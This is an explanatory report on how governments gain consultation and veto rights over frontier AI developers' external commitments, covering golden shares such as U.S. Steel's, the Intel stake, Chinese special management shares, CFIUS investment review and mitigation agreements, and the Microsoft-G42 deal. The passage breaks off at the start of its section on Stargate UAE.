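# Government consultation and veto rights over frontier AI developers' outside deals and commitments

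## What consultation and veto rights are, and which commitments they reach

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that train some of the most capable AI models, to withhold new models from the British government's AI Security Institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

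Government consultation and veto rights give the state this kind of say in settled legal form. The company stays in private hands, but it must tell the government about certain decisions, or get its agreement, before binding itself to an outsider. The companies here are frontier developers, or "labs", which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An external commitment is any undertaking such a developer gives to an outsider, from an ordinary sale to a public promise about safety. Journalists described the British episode as a request, which a company can ignore at the risk of losing the government's goodwill, whereas ignoring a veto right breaks the law or a contract.

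### From notice to direction

A government's say can range from a right to be told first to a right to give orders. The table lists these rights from weakest to strongest.

| Right | Who can do what | If the government stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer must tell an agency before the decision takes effect; the agency has nothing to decide | The developer goes ahead |
| Consultation | The agency may comment; the developer must consider the comments, then decides for itself | The developer goes ahead once the time for comment has run out |
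| Objection within a deadline | The agency may stop the decision, provided it objects in time | Silence counts as clearance |
| Prior consent | The developer may not act until the agency agrees | Silence works as a refusal for as long as it lasts |
| Power to direct | The government may order, forbid or change a decision on its own initiative | The developer stays free to act, with no promise that this will last |

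Notice is harmless on its own, but an agency that learns of a decision early has time to use another power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed a similar duty, requiring developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters with the government, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A duty to report after the event gives the government information but no chance to speak before a company commits itself. Trump's AI task force announced a duty of this kind on 9 October 2026, when it said developers must report security incidents.

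Consultation adds a duty to listen, but it is vulnerable to delay. Unless the text sets a deadline for comments, a developer cannot know how long to wait for a reply, and a slow agency ends up with something close to a veto.

Objection and prior consent are both veto rights, since either lets the government stop a decision. They differ in what happens if the government doesn't respond: under a right of objection the company can go ahead, while under a prior consent requirement it can't. Under the European Union's merger law, the European Commission has 25 working days for a first review of most deals, and a merger is treated as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. A company that needs an American export licence has no permission until the licence is granted, so officials can block the export without formally refusing it by leaving the application undecided. American merger law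 gives the agencies less power than the Commission has. Companies must usually wait 30 days after notifying a large deal, but the agencies normally have to persuade a court to stop it.

A power to direct lets the government act without waiting for a company to propose anything. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial mobilisation, the President can require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other customers' orders.

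Most of these rights also have voluntary counterparts. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations cleared for early use, and could choose those partners together with the government. This amounts to notice with some consultation. The order contains no procedure for resolving disagreements over the partners, and it expressly rules out reading the framework as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

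The disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved agencies' existing legal authority, including any power over exports or investment. Practice may also have gone beyond the order's text. The Cairo Review reported that several AI executives came to believe the government expected early access and continuous consultation around major launches. This second-hand account does not establish a legal duty.

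### Six kinds of external commitment

Each right applies only to certain events or types of deal, called its triggers. A power over foreign shareholders, for example, does not cover a developer's promise to a rival, so it helps to sort the commitments by type first.

The simplest kind of commitment is a sale of a model, or access to one on other terms. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that Anthropic did not give its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute, explaining that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Developers routinely choose their customers, and consultation or veto rights become relevant when a government claims a say in that choice.

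Compute and cloud contracts secure the chips and data centres on which developers train and run their models. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services. Deals for domestic capacity between two American companies ordinarily trigger neither export controls nor foreign-investment review, but a supplier will usually need an export licence to put the same advanced chips in a data centre in the Gulf. A cloud company can also prompt the government to get involved. According to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggested that Amazon Web Services alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, in the episode that led to a temporary government restriction on access.

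Investments and mergers are the third kind, and the hardest to recognise from the outside. Freshfields' *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026) describes AI deals that stop short of a takeover: minority stakes, strategic partnerships, licences and "acqui-hires", in which a buyer hires a company's staff instead of buying the company. The United States, Britain, Germany and six other countries it lists can require notification of significant shareholdings that do not give the investor control. Some authorities can also review deals below the normal filing thresholds. When Microsoft hired much of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection in 2024 and licensed its technology, Britain's competition authority treated the hiring and licence together as a merger, then cleared it. A developer therefore cannot tell from a deal's size or label whether a government will have a say.

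A developer can also make an agreement directly with a foreign government. In July 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Britain that covered, among other things, security research and the use of AI in public services. Such documents often create no enforceable obligation, but the government may still make plans based on them. Giving a model to a foreign state's testing body is both an access decision and a dealing with a foreign government, so a clause that mentioned only one would invite a dispute over whether it covered the other.

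Pledges to rival developers are rarer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The government can intervene in such pledges through competition law, since an agreement among rivals to hold back can look like a cartel even when the motive is safety.

The last category is public safety pledges. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year.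 They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The government helped set these terms and will presumably want to hear before a company changes them, but that expectation is weaker than a written consultation right.

### Formal independence

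A developer subject to a veto right can remain formally independent, keeping its shareholders, board and legal liability, while one class of its decisions needs outside consent. Its directors still answer for the company's conduct, and the company still pays its debts. If a lab signs an access agreement and an agency then refuses consent, any claim the contract gives the partner is against the lab, and the agency owes the partner nothing under the contract. Because the agency controls the decision but the lab may have to pay for it, companies care a great deal about how a contract allocates the risk of refusal.

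Consultation and veto rights are separate from ownership. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but agreed to take no board seat and to vote with Intel's board on most matters. An ordinary shareholder with that many votes might have had more influence over the company's deals. A government can also block a transaction without owning any shares. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that the contest over frontier AI has moved from who owns the labs to who has authority over the release and use of their models, and that Washington is likely to keep gaining such authority while the labs stay private. The usual name for that gradual gain is soft nationalization.

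Product regulation also differs from a veto right. A general safety rule applies to every firm that makes the product, and a firm can read the rule beforehand and comply without asking anyone. Under a veto right, an official decides whether a particular commitment can go ahead, and the decision may depend on the partner's nationality or on current politics. The two overlap when a regulator must approve each new product before release. For frontier models, such a licensing requirement would cover far more than outside deals.

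A private investor may hold a veto too, typically over the issue of new shares or the sale of the company. The investor bargains for it, uses it to protect its money and can trade it away for a better price. A government acts, or claims to act, for public ends, and may hold its veto by statute, without the company's agreement. A private veto can help to trigger a government one. Freshfields warns that a minority investor's veto rights may draw the attention of merger authorities because such rights suggest influence over a strategically important business.

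### Where the leverage comes from, and who holds it

A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto specified decisions, regardless of how much the share is worth. A government that reviews foreign investments can block a deal or let it proceed under a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which the companies accept security conditions. Export law lets a government require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad, or gives foreign persons access to them. A government that is a large customer can attach terms to its purchases or threaten to buy elsewhere. Charity law gives state attorneys general a say in decisions that affect a nonprofit's assets or its control over a developer. Competition law lets authorities challenge mergers, as well as agreements among rivals.

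Separate bodies in the US government hold these powers, and the Commerce Department has the widest range of roles. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers most export licences for commercial technology, while its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models by voluntary agreement with developers. The department must also promote the trade it regulates. Trump's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to establish a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI technology.

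The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary. It reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses, and some smaller investments, for risks to national security. CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate conditions or send the case to the President, who alone can prohibit the deal. If the parties have not filed with CFIUS, it can still open a review after the deal closes. It ordinarily cannot review a developer's sale of model access to a foreign customer if the sale involves no investment.

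The Office of the National Cyber Director is part of the Executive Office of the President and advises on cyber policy. The request about British testers came from this office, according to the Politico story that Mint relayed, although the office does not issue export licences or approve investments. Under the June order, the head of the National Security Agency consults the office's director and several other officials before deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".

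Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and it tests advanced models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. It had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but not to Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model. The institute can report its findings and ask for changes, but it cannot compel an American lab to hand over a model, and it cannot veto or delay the release.

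The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission share enforcement of federal competition law. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate its AI cases and deal with the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of that force a month earlier, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's vice chair, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, said on 4 November that "in the next week or two" it would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI labs, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

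## Special shares that carry a veto

A company sets up a golden share by creating a special class of stock in its charter, the document that sets shareholders' rights and the board's limits, and issuing one share of it to the government. The charter lists decisions the company may not take without the government's written consent. The share need not pay a dividend or carry any other vote.

The charter can also make a decision void if the board takes it without the required consent. When a company breaks a promise in an ordinary contract, its decision is usually still valid, but it owes compensation or faces a court order. A void decision is worse for an outside partner, who may be unable to enforce a sale or licence that the company had no power to agree to.

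Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain developed the golden share in the 1980s, when it was selling state companies to private investors but wanted to keep some of them out of foreign or hostile hands. Ministers often bargained with these shares or gave them up. In 1988 the Treasury let BP take over the oil company Britoil after BP made commitments about Britoil's business in Scotland. A year later the government waived its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar, more than a year before the share was due to expire, and Ford bought the company. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) gives the defence companies BAE Systems in Britain and Thales in France as current examples, although the European Union's highest court has ruled against several other golden shares.

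### The U.S. Steel share

The US government acquired its first golden share in June 2025, according to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review. Japan's Nippon Steel had agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025 on national security grounds, and President Trump reopened the case that April. Trump's order of 13 June, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, kept the prohibition in force unless the companies signed a national security agreement with the Treasury and complied with it. The deal closed five days later.

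The agreement is confidential, but the companies published a summary and U.S. Steel filed its new charter. Nippon promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028 and a board with a majority of American citizens, according to Friedman and colleagues. Three independent directors supervise compliance and report to both the government and the board. The government also received one share of Class G preferred stock, which it cannot transfer and which pays no dividend. The share carries the consent rights and the right to appoint one independent director.

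Under the charter, the consent must come from Donald Trump, by name, or someone he designates while he is president, and otherwise from the Treasury and Commerce Departments, which monitor the agreement. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) concluded that his successors would not hold the same powers. But a White House official told CNBC that later presidents could take up the veto themselves or designate someone to hold it, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). The charter's wording supports the Associated Press' reading, but the difference may be small in practice. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official interviewed by S&P Global (2025), pointed out that the agencies ultimately report to the president.

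The companies got some protection against a hostile designee. S&P Global found that the charter bars the designee from being affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace U.S. Steel's management. In November 2025 Trump named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, as the designee and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that he himself held the share.

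Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the consent clause from the June 2025 charter. The clause covers ten kinds of decisions. Trump's letter refers to a later version of the charter, so the table gives the terms when the deal closed.

| Decision that needs consent | Time limit | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Amending or waiving any part of the charter | None | Changes for which the security agreement itself provides |
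| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States | None | Nothing |
| Cutting, waiving or delaying the promised investments | Follows the investment schedule | The duty depends on the company getting permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling a production site | 18 June 2027 for Granite City; 18 June 2035 for all others | "Temporary Idling" and events beyond the company's control |
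| Departing from the two departments' recommendations on trade actions | None | Nothing |
| Making a material acquisition of an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None | Acquisitions that are not material |
| Letting average spot prices over six months fall below 85% of a market index | None | Sales under longer contracts |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | None | State-bank finance on commercial terms; help for research in Japan |
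| Cutting employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 | Nothing |
| Making material changes to where the company gets raw materials and steel in the United States | None | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers, for example when supplies run short |

The share is perpetual, so most of the items on the list will remain in force after the protection for plants and wages ends. Several items concern the company's dealings with outsiders: which companies it buys, what it charges, where it gets supplies and whether it takes a foreign government's money. A golden share can therefore cover external commitments as well as internal matters such as where the company has its headquarters.

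Summaries of the clause have overstated it. Techdirt describes a veto over executive compensation and pricing strategy, but the text covers only cuts in base salary and spot prices well below the market. Ali Oktay, an analyst at S&P Global, thought the price floor added little because U.S. Steel already sells much of its output at fixed or index-linked prices. The companies' own summary includes a veto over moving production or jobs abroad. The June clause doesn't list that separately, though its limits on closures and sourcing would cover many such moves.

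The clause requires the president's prior consent but sets no deadline for his answer and no standard for his decision. In a letter published by Rep. Mrvan's office, members of Congress complained that it was unclear how the administration would reach its decisions and which stakeholders it would consult. They wanted the steelworkers' union to take part.

U.S. Steel's charter, as quoted in The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*, makes any act taken without the required consent "null and void ab initio", meaning from the outset. Breaching the security agreement would also violate the condition on which Trump allowed the merger. Neither remedy is easy to use. A court can declare the sale of a plant void, but declaring a shutdown void does not by itself put anyone back to work, and undoing a $14 billion merger over one plant would be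 drastic. *Tools of Statecraft* treats the government's rights as enforceable, but cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, who considers its enforcement options fairly weak.

### The dispute over Granite City

The first test came within three months. Granite City Works in Illinois no longer made raw steel because U.S. Steel had idled one of its blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023 (Levy, *US Steel changes course and will keep processing raw steel*). Its roughly 800 workers processed slabs sent from elsewhere. On 5 September 2025, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop sending slabs at the end of October. The United Steelworkers' *Not So Fast* (2025) described this as "effectively shutting down the plant".

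The company said it would lay nobody off and cut nobody's pay, and that workers would maintain the plant so it could restart, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. *Tools of Statecraft* says all 800 employees were about to lose their jobs, which does not match that report.

Whether the plan needed consent depended on whether it counted as "Temporary Idling", which the charter exempts and capitalizes as a defined term. A steel plant with no steel to process is idle in the ordinary sense, even if its workers are all still paid. The promise about pay addressed only the separate limit on salary cuts. U.S. Steel could cite the maintenance work as evidence that it meant to keep the option of restarting, but it had announced no restart date. Levy reported that U.S. Steel maintained it was in full compliance with the agreement. No court or arbitrator ever ruled on the question.

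*Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, without waiting for a ruling, phoned the chief executive, David Burritt, and dismissed the idea of paying workers at an idle plant as "nonsense". The company reversed its decision on 19 September. In a statement carried by The Japan Times (2025), it said that it would continue supplying slabs and that its aim had been "to maintain flexibility".

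*Tools of Statecraft* counts this as a veto that the government exercised. The White House described it more narrowly, saying it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", as Transport Topics reported. The union credited its own campaign, which included appeals to politicians and plans for a rally of hundreds of members. All of these pressures pushed against the plan, so nobody can say how much the share achieved by itself. It did give Lutnick a legal right to point to from the start, and U.S. Steel gave way without making him prove that the right applied.

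In December 2025, U.S. Steel said it would restart one of Granite City's blast furnaces, citing customer demand. The charter's protection for the plant still ends in June 2027, after which the company can close it without asking for consent under that provision.

### Intel and the wider portfolio

The government's stake in Intel is worth far more but gives it much less control. Under the deal announced on 22 August 2025, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for about $8.9 billion. Fortune (2026) valued the stake at $42 billion in July 2026. Intel said at the time of the deal that the government received no board seat and no other governance or information rights, and that it gave up most of its freedom to vote its shares.

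The government did obtain one right that bears on a future deal. A five-year warrant lets it buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Intel can sell control of that business without the government's consent, but the warrant discourages a sale because exercising it would dilute existing shareholders, who would lose more now that the share price has risen.

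In exchange, the government gave up some leverage it already had. Intel had promised to build factories in return for grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 programme to subsidise American chipmaking, and the Commerce Department could try to recover money if the company fell short. Under the new deal, the department accelerated the payments and treated most of those obligations as discharged, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. Washington may have had more contractual power over where Intel builds as a grant-maker than it now has as a shareholder. That comparison leaves out informal influence, such as Trump's call for Intel's chief executive to resign, made days before he announced the deal.

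By December 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had counted government stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Council on Foreign Relations had earlier counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, but its total covers announced deals, including "quasi-equity" ones, rather than companies.

Neither figure is a count of vetoes. Of the six holdings CBS News describes, only the U.S. Steel share carries an explicit power to block corporate decisions. The others involve ordinary shares, preferred stock or warrants in chip and mining companies, though such agreements can contain consent rights that a short description omits. Fortune found no consolidated public ledger of the government's stakes, and it has not been established how many of the 41 carry vetoes.

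### Special management shares in China

Chinese authorities have combined the two approaches by taking a small equity stake with a board seat and specific vetoes. These stakes, which Chinese policy documents call special management shares, are typically 1% of a subsidiary that runs a large internet company's domestic services. A 1% holder would lose any ordinary vote, so its influence comes from the board seat and the shareholders' agreement.

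In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by China's internet regulator, took a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary of TikTok's parent, ByteDance. The subsidiary holds licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese apps, and the state investor appointed one of its three directors. According to Techdirt, TikTok has said the arrangement covers only the business behind Douyin, its Chinese sister app, not ByteDance as a whole or TikTok abroad.

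In 2020, a state investor bought 1% of an operating subsidiary of Weibo, a social network with shares listed in New York. According to Weibo's filings, the investor can appoint a director and veto certain content decisions and some of the subsidiary's future financings. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a regulator-backed fund had also taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary.

On paper, these shares give the state less than a general say over the parent company's deals. They mainly cover what a platform publishes and, secondarily, its financing. But a state director learns of plans before the company commits to them, while an outside holder of consent rights may not. The Chinese state also has licensing and censorship powers over the same companies, so its influence does not come only from a 1% stake.

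### Legal authority and objections

Almost no American statute expressly authorises the government to demand shares from a private company. The administration has instead relied on broad wording in laws written for other purposes, and on the companies' agreement.

For U.S. Steel, the relevant law is Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which governs the review of foreign acquisitions. It lets CFIUS "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to reduce a security risk from the transaction. Officials had traditionally used that power to write contracts. According to Lawfare, nothing in the wording rules out a golden share, and a company that dislikes the condition can abandon the deal.

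*Tools of Statecraft* goes further and argues that a legal challenge would probably fail. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. They can review the terms of a security agreement, but those terms need only resolve a concern that the executive itself has defined. In *Ralls v. CFIUS*, a 2014 case about a Chinese-owned company's wind farms, a federal appeals court did require that the affected company be told of the official action, shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to rebut it. Those rights help a company contest the government's reasoning, but they do not entitle it to a deal without conditions.

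The legal basis for the Intel stake is the CHIPS Act, which funds domestic chip factories and gives the Commerce Department wide freedom over the form of its agreements. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment requiring the department to take warrants or equity, but the Senate never adopted it. Lawfare concludes that the Intel deal probably complies with the letter of the law but departs from its spirit, because the government released Intel from construction commitments that the subsidies were meant to secure. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also requires an agency to get specific authority from Congress before acquiring a corporation that will act as an agency, which is mainly a risk for majority stakes.

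Most of these questions stay out of court because the companies consent. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 against their owners' wishes, the owners sued and won. Intel and U.S. Steel signed their agreements, so neither has much reason to sue, even if the alternative was unattractive. Lawfare predicts that if the government regularly demands shares in return for contracts, permits or licences, a company will eventually refuse and go to court. Reason (2026) reported on a Republican bill to write the practice of taking stakes into law.

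The policy objections are harder to answer. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government should be a neutral referee, and that it stops being one when it has a stake in one of the teams. He also objected that the administration had built its portfolio without congressional approval. His point about divided interests applies most directly to Intel, where the government profits if the company does well. A golden share gives the government no direct financial return, as another Cato Institute commentary acknowledges, so the worry there is how officials use their discretion. An official who can approve or block an acquisition without giving reasons can ask for something unrelated in return.

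*Tools of Statecraft* defends that discretion as flexibility. An ordinary security agreement tends to impose fixed prohibitions, whereas a company under a golden share can try to persuade the government to allow a particular decision. This argument has some merit, especially in an industry where a list of forbidden deals would soon be out of date. But a company cannot plan around an official's unpredictable future decisions the way it can around a fixed rule. Friedman and colleagues also note that an open-ended veto is hard to reconcile with Trump's own investment policy, which told CFIUS to stop using overly complex and open-ended agreements.

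### Whether any frontier developer has issued one

No American frontier developer has disclosed issuing a golden share to any government, and none appears among the holdings that CBS News described in December 2026. Trump has considered a stake in Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry, but said on 23 November that legal concerns had held him back. Sanders's bill for 50% public stakes in the largest AI companies, described in The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026), is still a proposal.

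The closest existing cases are in China, where ByteDance and Alibaba train large general-purpose models and have subsidiaries in which state investors hold special stakes. The authorities took those stakes in media and internet businesses, and the known terms do not amount to a veto over the sale or release of an AI model.

An American lab could create such a share without technical difficulty. Anthropic has already issued a special class of stock to a private trust, whose trustees use it to elect directors. It would be harder for a government to induce a lab to issue one. Intel accepted the government as a shareholder when it was struggling and had grant money at stake. According to Lawfare, most chipmakers would have turned down subsidies with such a condition a few years earlier. A lab with plenty of private capital could do the same. The method that worked with U.S. Steel requires a foreign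 investor whose deal falls under CFIUS's jurisdiction, and the government would still have to tie its conditions to a risk arising from that deal.

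## Government review of foreign investment and partnerships

CFIUS can review an investment in an American frontier developer only if the investor is foreign, and its power depends on what control or access the investor gets. It can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business, meaning the power to decide important matters, whether or not the person uses it. A 2018 law extended review to some smaller stakes in businesses with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. These stakes are covered if they give the investor a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in decisions about the technology or data. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* describes the law as the most comprehensive revision of the review process since 2007.

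CFIUS usually has no authority over a foreign fund's purchase of a few per cent of a lab if the fund gets none of those things. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell whether it looked at an investment like this one.

### From filing to presidential order

The buyer and the American business file jointly with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), they can submit a full written notice or a shorter declaration, which suits deals with more limited security questions. Filing is required for some investments, mainly those involving a large foreign-government interest or technology that would need an export licence to be shared with the investor. It is voluntary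 for most other deals.

A company that skips a voluntary filing can close its deal at once, but CFIUS can review the deal at any time afterwards. ByteDance bought the American video app Musical.ly in November 2017 and merged it into TikTok. The US government later reviewed the purchase and ordered ByteDance to divest TikTok's American assets in August 2020, as Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* recounts. Companies file voluntarily because clearance protects the parties from such a review, unless they gave false information or seriously breach their commitments.

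CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. For a notice, it has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary cases. If the case reaches the President, he then has 15 days to decide. Parties who are still negotiating near the deadline often withdraw and refile, which restarts the review period.

Officials use that time to assess whether the investor has the intent and ability to do harm, whether the American business has a weakness the investor could exploit, and how bad the consequences would be. An investor with a clean record may still raise concerns if its government could compel it to hand over what it learns. If officials find an unresolved risk, they try to address it with conditions on the deal.

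When CFIUS thinks conditions would not adequately address the risks of a deal, it usually tells the parties, and many abandon the deal. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that withdrawals and abandonments rose in 2025, while presidents made only four decisions in 2024 and 2025 combined. To prohibit a deal, the President must find that there is credible evidence the foreign investor might act to impair national security, and that other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat. The President can stop a pending deal or order the buyer to sell what it has already bought, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the order.

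### What a mitigation agreement has to achieve

CFIUS says it may use its mitigation authority only when other laws do not adequately address the risk and the mitigation measures will resolve it. The measures must also be reasonably calculated to be effective, to let officials verify compliance, and to allow monitoring and enforcement.

These tests rule out many terms that companies might offer. Suppose a foreign cloud company invests in a lab, and officials fear that it will copy the lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Barring the investor's staff from the lab's buildings would be ineffective if they could still download the weights from elsewhere. A promise not to influence research might be effective if the investor kept it, but officials would struggle to verify it because an informal conversation with a researcher leaves no record. A ban on giving the investor's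 staff login credentials for the weights is easier to check against access logs. Someone still has to read the logs and be able to act on them, so the agreement also needs a right of inspection, an auditor or security officer whom the government trusts, and a penalty for violations.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official applied the same tests to September's White House accord and found that it did not legally require the signatories to change their behaviour.

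The Treasury and at least one other agency with relevant expertise oversee each agreement. *Foreign Investment in the U.S* (2024), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the number of agreements had nearly quadrupled in a decade. It made five recommendations for better monitoring and enforcement, and the Treasury accepted all of them. By the end of 2025 CFIUS was overseeing 234 agreements and conditions, according to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. Its monitoring agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. At that rate the average agreement would get a visit about once every six years, though officials can also rely on auditors and company reports.

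Officials have continued to impose conditions despite Trump's policy against open-ended agreements. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) counts 25 notices with mitigation measures or conditions in 2025, the same number as in 2024.

Since December 2024, the maximum penalty for breaking an agreement with CFIUS has been the highest of $5 million, the value of the transaction and the value of the party's interest in the American business. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed a $60 million penalty against the phone company T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and being slow to report some of the incidents. Pillsbury notes that the CFIUS report for 2025 disclosed no civil penalties, though CFIUS may have imposed some without disclosing them.

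### What explanation a blocked company is owed

*Ralls v. CFIUS* is the leading case on the rights of a company whose deal is blocked. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies that planned to build wind turbines in Oregon, in and around airspace where the US Navy trained. Ralls closed the purchase without notifying CFIUS. CFIUS later asked for a notice, then ordered Ralls to stop construction and stay off the sites. That September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Neither CFIUS nor the president told Ralls what evidence had led to the orders.

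Ralls sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled partly in its favour. The court held that although judges could not review the President's security findings, they could review whether he had followed a fair procedure. It also held that because Ralls already owned the project companies, due process entitled it to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before the President decided.

Under the ruling, the government could still withhold classified evidence and reach the same decision again. Ralls did not get its wind farms cleared, and it settled with the government in 2015. A buyer whose deal has not closed may have a weaker claim, because the court relied on property that Ralls had already acquired. An unclassified summary of the evidence can still help a developer or its investor. If the summary shows that officials are worried about one data centre or one customer, the company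 can offer to exclude it from the deal.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and said its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. This was an American investment in an Emirati company, the reverse of what CFIUS normally reviews. American officials had leverage because G42 wanted advanced American chips, which needed export licences.

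Members of Congress had already raised concerns about G42's links with Chinese companies, including the telecoms manufacturer Huawei. G42 denied wrongdoing and said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, took part in talks on the terms under which G42 could work with Microsoft.

The result was what Microsoft called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft described it as a binding agreement, developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, in which the two companies gave both governments assurances. It was not a treaty, despite its name. The companies have not published the text, so what is known of it comes from their statements and press reports.

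| Subject | What is public | What the public record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Trade law, security, responsible AI and business integrity | The detailed duties under each heading |
| Chinese equipment | Press reports said G42 agreed to remove it from its operations | Which equipment, by when, and who checks |
| Advanced chips and model weights | Smith said a later phase could involve transferring them, subject to American approval | What G42 must do before each transfer |
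| Enforcement | Smith said Microsoft could impose financial penalties and take G42 to arbitration in London | Whether either government can enforce the agreement itself |
| Changes to the agreement | Nothing | Whether either government must consent |

The arbitration clause lets Microsoft act against G42 without going through Emirati courts. Smith said Microsoft could also seek to seize G42's assets in other countries. These options make the agreement firmer than a public pledge, but Microsoft would be in the awkward position of policing a company it had invested in and also had as a customer. The US government could push Microsoft to do so by withholding later licences, regardless of the contract's terms.

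The agreement is hard to judge by the CFIUS tests, which did not formally apply to it. It can be enforced through arbitration in London, but whether it is effective and verifiable depends on technical terms that are not public, such as who can log in to the servers and whether anyone outside the two companies inspects them. In July 2024 two Republican House committee chairmen asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the partnership went further, but they had no power to veto the deal.

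### Stargate UAE

OpenAI's project with G42 began with an agreement between governments. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced a partnership on AI and plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. The UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones and to guard against the diversion of American technology.

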